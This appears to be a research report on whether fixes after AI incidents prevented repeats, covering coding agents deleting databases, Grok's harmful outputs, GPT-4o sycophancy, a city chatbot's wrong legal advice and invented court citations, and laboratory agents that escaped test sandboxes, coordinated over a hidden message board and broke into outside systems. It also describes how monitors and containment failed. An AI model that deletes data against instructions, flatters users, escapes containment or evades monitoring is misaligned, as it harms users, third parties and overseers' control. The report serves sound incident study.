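Two undated posts on a user forum describe later trouble with Replit's agent. In *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a user says the agent deleted a customer's database twice, the second time after being told never to do it again. Another user replied that the agent should no longer be able to touch a live database and suspected that the app was using its development database for live data. If so, the separation between development and live databases existed but did not protect this customer. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user blames the agent for connecting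 an app to the wrong live database, which took eight hours to fix. This is a different mechanism from deletion, since the data still existed. Neither post includes confirmation from Replit, so these are at most possible repeats.

Claude Code has continued to appear in reports of deletions since the DataTalks.Club accident. By September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* had covered another alleged case. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups had saved only part of the data. Neither case tests Grigorev's fix, which covered only his own platform. The agent no longer runs any commands there, so the platform's exposure to this failure is close to zero.

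Repeat incidents at Railway could be hard for outsiders to see, because a customer who restores a deleted volume within 48 hours has little reason to write about it. Railway's records of cancelled deletions would show how often customers restore volumes this way.

There is no clear later incident for Kiro, or for Codex after its July update. Codex users had reported deletions before that update, including one in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, where the agent allegedly deleted files outside its project folder. OpenAI has redesigned the Windows sandbox, which now restricts writing and network access more tightly. Gadget Hacks notes that Codex can still read much of a developer's machine. It could therefore find a forgotten token, as the PocketOS agent did, though the network limits might stop it from using the token.

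Antigravity did not qualify for the table but has a similar history. After the deleted partition of November 2025, another user reported a wiped system drive on July 21, 2026, in *CRITICAL BUG*. In the undated *Antigravity Delete My C: Drive*, a user says it happened twice. There is no known fix between these events, so they are evidence that the failure continues, but not that any particular remedy failed.

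These cases offer limited support for the hypothesis. Confirmed repeats followed advice at Cursor, and none followed any of the four or five structural fixes, but both advice-only cases come from the same product, so they are not independent. The companies also differ in more than their fixes. Replit and Railway acted within days of accidents that drew wide attention, while Cursor answered these users in its own support forum, so publicity may have influenced the choice of fix.

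A handful of famous cases is too few to establish a repeat rate. Even if the five structural fixes were a random sample and none had a repeat, the true share with a repeat could be as high as about 45% at 95% confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases are not a random sample, the follow-up ranges from about five months for Codex to 17 for Replit, and nobody has published how much the agents ran in that time.

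Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises a collection of 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, which could help researchers find more postmortems. Cyera sells security products, including one for agents, so researchers would need to check its selection and descriptions against the original accounts.

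## Chatbots and generated text: repeated failures after prompt and policy fixes

Giving an agent a login with fewer permissions can stop it from deleting a database. It is less obvious which capability to remove from a chatbot that gives shopkeepers false legal advice, since all it does is answer questions. Companies, governments and courts have mostly responded to harmful text with written measures such as new prompts, disclaimers, policies and rules. Four series of incidents have a public record long enough to show what happened after these fixes.

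### Grok: prompts restored, published and rewritten

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly on the social network X, so outsiders notice its failures quickly. In February 2025, users found a line in its system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025), Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a recent hire and said the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He added that "the system is working as it should".

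Removing the line fixed the prompt but did not change who could edit it. According to xAI, someone made another unauthorised edit on May 14. Grok then began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI restored the old prompt, promised to publish its prompts and review changes more strictly, and planned a round-the-clock monitoring team.

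Restoring the prompt seems to have worked. By May 21, The Decoder found Grok using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about South Africa and about the Holocaust, whose death toll it had questioned a few days earlier. A week is a short test, but this kind of text-level fix should work, because the added text had apparently caused the failure and deleting it removed the cause. Fixing a failure by adding a prohibition is harder, because the model has to keep obeying it.

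Prompts were probably not the only influence on Grok's answers. In April tests, Grok still avoided its old criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI had removed the February line. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also adjusting the model in ways the prompt did not show.

Late on July 7, Grok received bad instructions again, this time through an update to code elsewhere in the system. The instructions were outdated, and for 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI experimented with the instructions to find the harmful ones, and Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it blamed. One told Grok to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply, which made Grok join in when a thread was full of hate speech. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI then removed the old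 code and "refactored the entire system", which is too vague to assign the fix to a control layer.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Reporters at the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. The answers shifted with the prompt, and by July 6, a day before the faulty update, the prompt already told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers.

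| Date | Failure | Change that xAI announced | Control layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump | Line removed | Instructions to the model |
| May 2025 | Unprompted claims about South Africa | Prompt restored; stricter review; prompts published; monitoring | Instructions to the model; review is permissions if enforced, otherwise guidance for people; the rest only detects |
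| July 8, 2025 | Antisemitic replies | Old code removed, system reworked | Instructions to the model, possibly architecture |
| July 15, 2025 | Grok gave a meme as its surname and looked up Musk's opinions | Prompt lines added | Instructions to the model |
| January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Editing block; regional block; paying users only | Filter; permissions |

The May failure had the same cause as the February one, an employee's edit that nobody else had approved. The July failure counts as a repeat only under a broader definition, such as "harmful instructions reached the public before anyone tested them". xAI had designed its review rules to stop unauthorised edits by individuals, and a rule that covered only the prompt file would not have caught a code update. Growing use does not explain either failure well, because each began within hours of a change to the instructions.

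One of the July 15 faults was a side effect of the earlier incident. Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. It also searched for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. According to Willison (2025), xAI added a line requiring answers to come from the model's "independent analysis". Unlike the prompt restored in May, that line has to override the model's default behavior.

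In January 2026, after users had used Grok to undress women and children in photographs, xAI introduced stronger controls. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) lists a block on editing real people into revealing clothing through the public Grok account, a regional block on such images where they are illegal, and a rule that only paying subscribers could create images. The subscriber rule is a permission, while the editing block presumably depends on a filter, because software has to recognise real people and revealing clothing.

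Nine Reuters reporters then tried to get around the limits (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, Reuters, 2026). The public account no longer produced as many images, but the separate Grok chatbot still made them, even when reporters warned that the subjects would feel humiliated, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The controls had failed to cover one way of producing the images, and controls on several of the coding agents had left similar gaps. Increased use cannot explain this result, because the reporters tested the system directly instead of counting complaints.

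*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of the user-generated Grok content it examined in mid-January. This finding is harder to interpret because Grok offered adult content as a feature, so the images were not necessarily of real people who had refused consent.

Grok failed again in August 2026, when it falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Grok's output attributed this to a prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as instructions. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, that explanation is weak evidence. If it is correct, the failure is related to the one in July 2025, when other people's posts also steered Grok's replies. The August failure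 has no known fix to classify.

### GPT-4o: a prompt for one night, then the old model

OpenAI used a prompt change only as a stopgap after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the more detailed postmortems of this kind of failure.

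The update combined several changes that had looked good separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change could reach users sooner, which is an advantage during an incident. It is unknown how well the change would have worked alone, because the old model replaced the faulty one less than two days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised further changes to training and system prompts.

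The rollback removed the faulty update but not the process that had approved it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. Afterwards, OpenAI began adding one and committed to blocking launches over problems in areas such as deception and personality, even when user trials look good. This is a permission that restricts OpenAI's own staff if release software blocks any model that fails the test, but guidance for people if managers read the result and decide. OpenAI's description sounds more like guidance.

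It is also difficult to judge whether sycophancy returned, because there are no sycophancy test scores from releases before April to compare with later ones. Complaints are a poor substitute, because even a rare fault would produce many of them among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time, and more as use grew.

The restored model was not free of sycophancy either. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The high rate of bad responses about self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for ChatGPT lasted until July 2025. Sycophancy may not have caused those failures, but a rollback also restores the old model's faults.

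### Air Canada and New York's MyCity bot

Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer about bereavement refunds, which led to a lawsuit. No repeat is known, but the airline reportedly suspended the chatbot, which would have prevented one.

Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small businesses, mentioned the case at a panel in March 2024 and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). His department had helped create a chatbot that answered business owners' questions as part of MyCity, the city's online services project. On March 29, The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY reported that the bot was telling businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and telling landlords they could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. This was wrong, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. The reports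 don't describe any business breaking the law by following the advice, so the wrong answers were, strictly speaking, AI hazards.

The page already carried a warning that the bot might produce incorrect or harmful content. Within days the city replaced it with a more prominent one telling visitors to check the bot's answers against the links provided and not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. On April 2, reporters asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

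A disclaimer does not change the answers, so it was predictable that the same system would fail in the same way again. At best, a disclaimer changes what readers do with the answers, and nobody seems to have measured that. The city also corrected some answers. Entrepreneur found that by that Friday the bot answered several of the reported questions correctly. A day earlier, according to ThePrint, it had still answered that shops could go cashless and had given the minimum wage as $15 instead of $16.

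The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city later improved more answers and seemed to narrow the questions the bot would accept. Visitors also had to click to accept the bot's limitations before using it. Software enforced that click, but this only guaranteed that a notice had appeared on the screen, so the fix still counts as guidance for people.

In March 2025 the city widened the bot's scope again, from business to city services in general. In tests for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked the bot how a business should dispose of its trash, and it replied that it had no information. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. In the city's own review, the bot had failed to answer 23 of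 48 questions that it should have answered.

In these examples the bot refused legitimate questions, whereas in the 2024 examples it confidently misstated the law. Narrowing its scope may have replaced one failure with another, although the city's own reports from July and August 2025 still listed inaccurate answers among the problems. The audit is good evidence that the bot remained unreliable, but weaker evidence that it kept misstating the law at the same rate.

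The city and the auditors disagreed on both the chatbot's accuracy and its rate of negative feedback. The city reported accuracy above 95%, but left out some of the questions people had asked. The auditors recalculated the figure for August and got 84.8% to 92.7%. The city also reported about 2.25% negative feedback, which it calculated by dividing the 50 negative ratings by all of the more than 2,200 questions. The auditors divided them by the 70 ratings that users left and got 71%. The city's method counts every unrated answer as satisfactory, while the auditors' method probably overstates dissatisfaction because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating.

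Mayor Zohran Mamdani's new administration shut the bot down by February 4, 2026. The shutdown was in effect an architecture fix, but the motive was largely to save money. Mamdani called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. For nearly two years before the shutdown, the city had relied mainly on warnings, corrections and limits on questions.

### Invented citations in court

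Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and some lawyers cite them without checking. Courts have publicly punished this since June 2023, when a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material.

The list grew from 149 cases on June 9, 2025 to 690 on December 16, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that it had 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The list gained about three entries a day in the first period and five in the second. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 for 2024 to 207 for 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October.

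Sanctions and warnings have not stopped fake citations across the profession. It is unclear whether they have reduced them, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Lawyers now use AI more, and judges and opponents have learned to look for fake citations. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in known cases, since people would then also have found many more from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair point, but few people have a reason to recheck old briefs. Growing use and closer checking could together account for much of the increase.

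Individual lawyers are a better test because a court has dealt with the same person before. Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, paid $2,500 for errors in briefs written with AI, then filed another brief with such errors in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief* (2026) reports that he had asked a second chatbot to verify the first one's citations. This filter had the same weakness as the system it was checking. The judge fined him $5,000 and ordered further courses on AI and legal ethics, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026).

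Rajan's is not the only repeat case. The National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* imposed case-ending sanctions in February 2026 because a lawyer had kept submitting false citations. The large firm Gordon Rees may also have repeated the error after a reprimand in December 2025. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) covers a new accusation two months later, but opposing counsel made it, and different lawyers may have written the two filings.

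Firm policies have failed too. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a firm of roughly 440 lawyers that had once required approval from its IT department and leadership before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time of the failure, lawyers only had to review the output meticulously. Another court had already sanctioned the lawyer who drafted the brief for at least 12 invalid citations. In another case, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that a lawyer named Sanders admitted breaking his firm's rule that lawyers personally confirm AI output. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a sanctioned lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees.

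All of these examples come from failures. When a policy leads a lawyer to catch a fake citation before filing, there is no court order to find, and many lawyers who were sanctioned once may never have repeated the mistake. Charlotin's data could help estimate how many did. But the fields that Vaquill AI lists include the type of party, not the lawyer's name, so a researcher would have to read the orders to identify the lawyers and then find out how often each had filed since.

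Courts usually respond with more guidance for people. A judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course and create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Another judge ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with colleagues as a lesson, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). One state now requires filings to verify that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it, while the Ninth Circuit required one from a single firm for two years. A certificate may remind a lawyer to check, but Rajan could have signed one believing that his second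 chatbot had already checked.

### Structural fixes for generated text

Invented citations are the easiest of these failures to address structurally, because they can be checked against an independent record. Software could extract every citation from a brief, look it up in a legal database, and block filing until each one matches a real decision. This would work even if the lawyer forgot the policy, but it would not catch every error.

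| What to check | How | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Look up the citation | A real case that decided something else |
| The quotation is genuine | Search the decision for the exact words | A genuine quotation out of context, or a false paraphrase |
| The case supports the argument | A lawyer reads it, or a model compares the texts | Whatever the reader or the model misses |

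Only the first two checks can be structural. The third is guidance for people if a lawyer does it and a filter if a model does it. Brinsa's example shows why the third check matters. The lawyer had cited real cases with invented quotations, and he corrected the brief by removing the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description. The corrected version would have passed both automatic checks. Wide use of those two checks might therefore sharply reduce invented cases while leaving distorted descriptions of real cases about as common as before.

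The check would reach more people if courts ran it than if law firms did. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries, or 59%, and no firm policy covers them. Stanford CIS analysed 114 US cases from Charlotin's data that involved lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms, where there may be nobody else to enforce a rule. The court would need a database that reliably distinguishes real decisions from the invented ones that now appear in legal databases.

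Buying a specialised research tool does not guarantee accurate answers. Many such tools retrieve real documents before the model writes its answer, but the model can still use those documents incorrectly. UNC Law Library cites a study that found these tools hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Charlotin's data suggests they are more reliable than general chatbots, though users of different tools may also differ in how carefully they check.

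New York's bot had the same limitation. The city had promised trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages, and the bot still got the minimum wage wrong. In a stricter design, the model would choose an official passage to display instead of writing the answer, and figures such as the minimum wage would come from a table that staff maintain. Air Canada could handle refund terms the same way. The model might still choose the wrong passage, but it could no longer invent a rule. The drawback is that the chatbot would become little more than a search engine, which both organisations already had in some form on their websites.

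For Grok, the useful permissions control what employees can change and what Grok can publish. Software could require a second employee to approve any change to the text that reaches the model, including text that other code inserts, and could release the change to a small share of users first. That might have stopped the May edit, and perhaps the July update if the reviewers had tested it on hostile threads. xAI can also stop Grok from posting, as it did on the evening of July 8. For images, it could block every version of Grok from editing photographs of real people, though this would also prevent the harmless edits that most people would want.

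Sycophancy can't be checked by looking something up, as a citation can, because whether an answer flatters someone depends on the person and the situation. OpenAI could make its release software reject any model that scores badly on a sycophancy test, but the score would still come from people or models judging sample conversations. Results from OpenAI's existing tests had generally looked good before the April release.

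## Fixes after incidents at AI laboratories and test institutes

AI developers also run agents internally, in training and in tests, and some of those agents affected outside systems in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, have published accounts of such events. OpenAI's accounts are the most useful for judging fixes, because the company made three rounds of changes between July and November, and agents got onto the internet again after each of the first two.

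Developers also have more choice about where to apply a fix than most organisations that use agents. PocketOS depended on its agent's vendor and its hosting provider for most of the changes it wanted. OpenAI trains the model, writes its prompts and runs the servers, so it could change all five control layers at once.

### A structural fix that held for two days

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. A few days earlier, OpenAI had fixed what looked like a smaller problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages had an outage on July 4, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable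 routes and restricted the requests that agents could send.

Software enforced these limits, so this was a structural fix in the permissions layer. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. An agent reached the public internet just after midnight on July 8 (UTC), about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The break-in at Hugging Face followed between July 11 and 13.

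The responders fixed only the problem they knew about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27, on-call staff traced an alert to agents using the service this way and advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what it meant that agents were communicating. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect, but agents soon made another.

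This is the clearest case so far of a failure returning after a structural fix. The fix was too narrow because, like a command deny-list, it closed only the routes that responders had found. Better communication between teams, which counts as guidance for people, might have led to a broader fix.

### What changed at each layer

OpenAI went much further after it found on July 20 that its agents were connected to the attack. It blocked the hacking test from running, cut outbound network access and later removed the package service from the research environment. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack.

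OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that it paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while its largest planned run stayed on hold. The table below classifies the August changes instead because the pause was temporary.

| Date in 2026 | Organisation | Change | Control layer |
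|---|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | OpenAI | Shared credential removed, known routes blocked | Permissions |
| July 20–25 | OpenAI | Hacking test blocked, package service removed, model shut down | Architecture |
| July | Anthropic | All cybersecurity tests halted | None, if temporary |
| August | OpenAI | Stronger sandboxes, tighter network limits | Architecture and permissions |
| August | OpenAI | Training to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Model changes |
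| August | OpenAI | Wider monitoring of agents' reasoning, with alerts to staff | None; detects only |
| August | OpenAI | Rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run | Guidance for people |
| September | OpenAI | Guidelines for safety documentation before major training continues | Guidance for people, unless software blocks the run |
| October | Anthropic | No live internet access in internal evaluations | Architecture if enforced |
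| October–November | OpenAI | Frontier training without live internet access | Architecture |
| October–November | OpenAI | Continual containment tests, central halt system | None; they find gaps and limit damage |

Some of the August changes were still in progress when OpenAI announced them. It wrote that it was "implementing" more isolated sandboxes and that some research was slowly resuming while other work needed further upgrades.

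The table doesn't include instructions to the model, although OpenAI's results suggest they can help a lot. OpenAI mentions prompt restrictions for restarted work but gives no details. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking tasks. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the system prompt and harness from OpenAI's public products than with the sparser prompts it uses to test research models.

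That hundredfold reduction is much larger than most prompt fixes can show, but the experiments are preliminary and OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together. The remaining risk still matters when many agents are running. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the test result carried over, about seven would still have joined, and any of them could have shared a way out with the others.

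OpenAI also made a large change to its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that it had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely. It now requires monitoring of the chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a task, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had adjusted the monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour it found in this incident.

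### Whether September was a repeat

An incident on September 20 was a fairer test of the monitors. An agent in a training run that should have been offline sent queries to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect this attempt.

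According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. In July, agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to contain them.

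The September failure was a repeat of July's if the failure is defined as an agent that should be offline getting online from OpenAI's research systems. This definition is fairer than one based on the exact software flaw, because OpenAI designed the August changes to keep high-risk work off the internet by any route. Under the narrower definition, September was not a repeat, but neither was the July 8 escape, because the agents used a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just closed.

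However, the event was not a repeat of the attack. The chatbot queries caused no known harm, which makes the event an AI hazard, and there is no report that agents with separate tasks worked together as they had in July. This conclusion could change, because Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not answered his questions about it.

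Kahn's conclusion that the August measures were insufficient is right about the network restrictions, but the combined measures worked better than in July, because staff knew about the escape within minutes and ended it the same day. It is unclear how much of the remaining failure came from the design and how much from changes that OpenAI had not finished. The number of training runs between August and September 20 is unknown, so there is no repeat rate to compare with July's.

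Disclosure dates could mislead anyone counting repeat failures here. By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more cases in which agents took unauthorised actions online. In one, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities learned of it only in September. A researcher who sorted incidents by publication date would count that case as a failure of the July and August fixes, although it happened before either fix.

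### OpenAI's third round of fixes

After the September event, OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools until October 1. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with more alignment work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The September run already had a safety case, but it contained a false assumption, so documentation helps only if someone tests its assumptions.

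OpenAI now does much more of that testing. It trains frontier models without live internet access, which removes the capability instead of limiting it. The agent in September was also supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, so the important change is how thoroughly OpenAI enforces and checks the separation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using its strongest models to attack the containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These are the same general kinds of failure as in July, but OpenAI found them through deliberate testing.

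OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Monitoring also stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A halt can prevent the harm that follows an escape, though not the escape itself. In July, three days passed between the first internet access and the break-in at Hugging Face, so even a slow shutdown would have prevented the break-in if somebody had ordered it.

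Training has run under this design for only about two months. Newer, more capable models will also be better at finding gaps, so a fix that held in October may not hold a year later.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations, and that two of the three had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them.

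Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the tests' unintended internet access to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. The prompt made things worse by telling Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. An instruction not to attack real systems would have had limited effect on a model that believed it couldn't reach any.

In October, Anthropic decided to end live internet access in its internal evaluations. This removes a capability if software enforces it. The decision alone would not have prevented the July disclosures, because somebody had connected those tests to the internet by mistake. Preventing that mistake requires checking that the environment is offline before each test, including tests that a partner runs.

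The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and continued, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a newer internal model stopped. This may mean that better training helps, but with one incident per model, the difference could also be chance. The newest model had also already gained access before it stopped.

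Anthropic published the number of evaluation runs its incidents came from, which is rare. Willison (2026) quotes its count of 141,006 runs, with three incidents across six of them. If the fixes did nothing and the incident rate stayed the same, another 141,006 runs would have about a 5% chance of producing no incidents (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic would therefore need roughly that many runs without an incident to have decent evidence of improvement. The relevant comparison is with tests in environments like the misconfigured one, because runs in a correctly configured environment had little chance of failing in this way.

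### AISI's missing instructions

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn what malicious users could do with them. During a test in July, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 such actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knew of no real-world harm, so this too was strictly an AI hazard.

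AISI said it was taking action in response, and the possible causes it described are things it could change. The agents had no explicit rules about internet use, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause, according to OpenAI's account of the tests. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that it had not been clear such instructions were necessary for models with alignment training. A setup error also left some tasks with no apparent solution, and AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. OpenAI found the same pattern in July, when 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

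Adding the missing rules would be a text-level fix, and repairing the tasks would remove one reason to break the rules, but neither would make unsanctioned actions impossible. AISI replayed the scenario for a report in October and found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. That message did not forbid the attack, so an explicit ban might work better. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside a test.

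AISI cannot retrain either model, so it can apply fixes only to its instructions, permissions and test environment. Cutting off internet access would make its tests safer, but AISI would learn less from them about what an attacker could do with the same model.

### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have studied the incidents more closely than the fixes. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. That period begins just after the first fix and ends a week before the July 20 containment. Their investigation therefore shows how agents behaved after the first fix failed, but could not test later fixes.

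CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged, validated key findings about the incident. JFrog, the package service's developer, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and validate patches. JFrog's work is the closest thing to an outside check of a particular fix, but it covers only the flaws in the package service, and OpenAI has since removed that service from the environment in question.

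METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's three incidents, for an initial term of eight weeks. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. To judge the October decision on internet access, METR or somebody else would need to inspect the environments afterwards and try to get out of them.

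## Vehicle recalls, device recalls and hospital reviews

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check on its own initiative whether a car fix worked. It can test repaired vehicles, demand the manufacturer's records and open a new investigation if failures continue. Medical devices also have a recall system, and hospitals have long ranked their corrective actions by expected effectiveness.

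### How a vehicle recall works

A recall begins when a manufacturer decides, sometimes under pressure from NHTSA, that its vehicles have a safety defect. It files a report describing the defect, the affected vehicles, the events that led to the decision and the remedy, which it must provide free. For automated driving, the remedy is usually a software update, so the car doesn't have to be taken to a garage. The manufacturer reports every quarter how many vehicles have received the remedy.

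Those quarterly figures count how many vehicles received the fix but don't measure whether it worked. If failures continue in updated vehicles, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, though it can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

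### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US vehicles with the system because Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", as NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) quotes the company.

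NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes to Autopilot. Tesla made the alerts larger on two models, tightened the attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, and increased monitoring just after a driver engages Autopilot. It also began to suspend Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera. Finally, it added a setting that lets drivers engage Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. With this setting on, a driver who accidentally cancels the steering also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.

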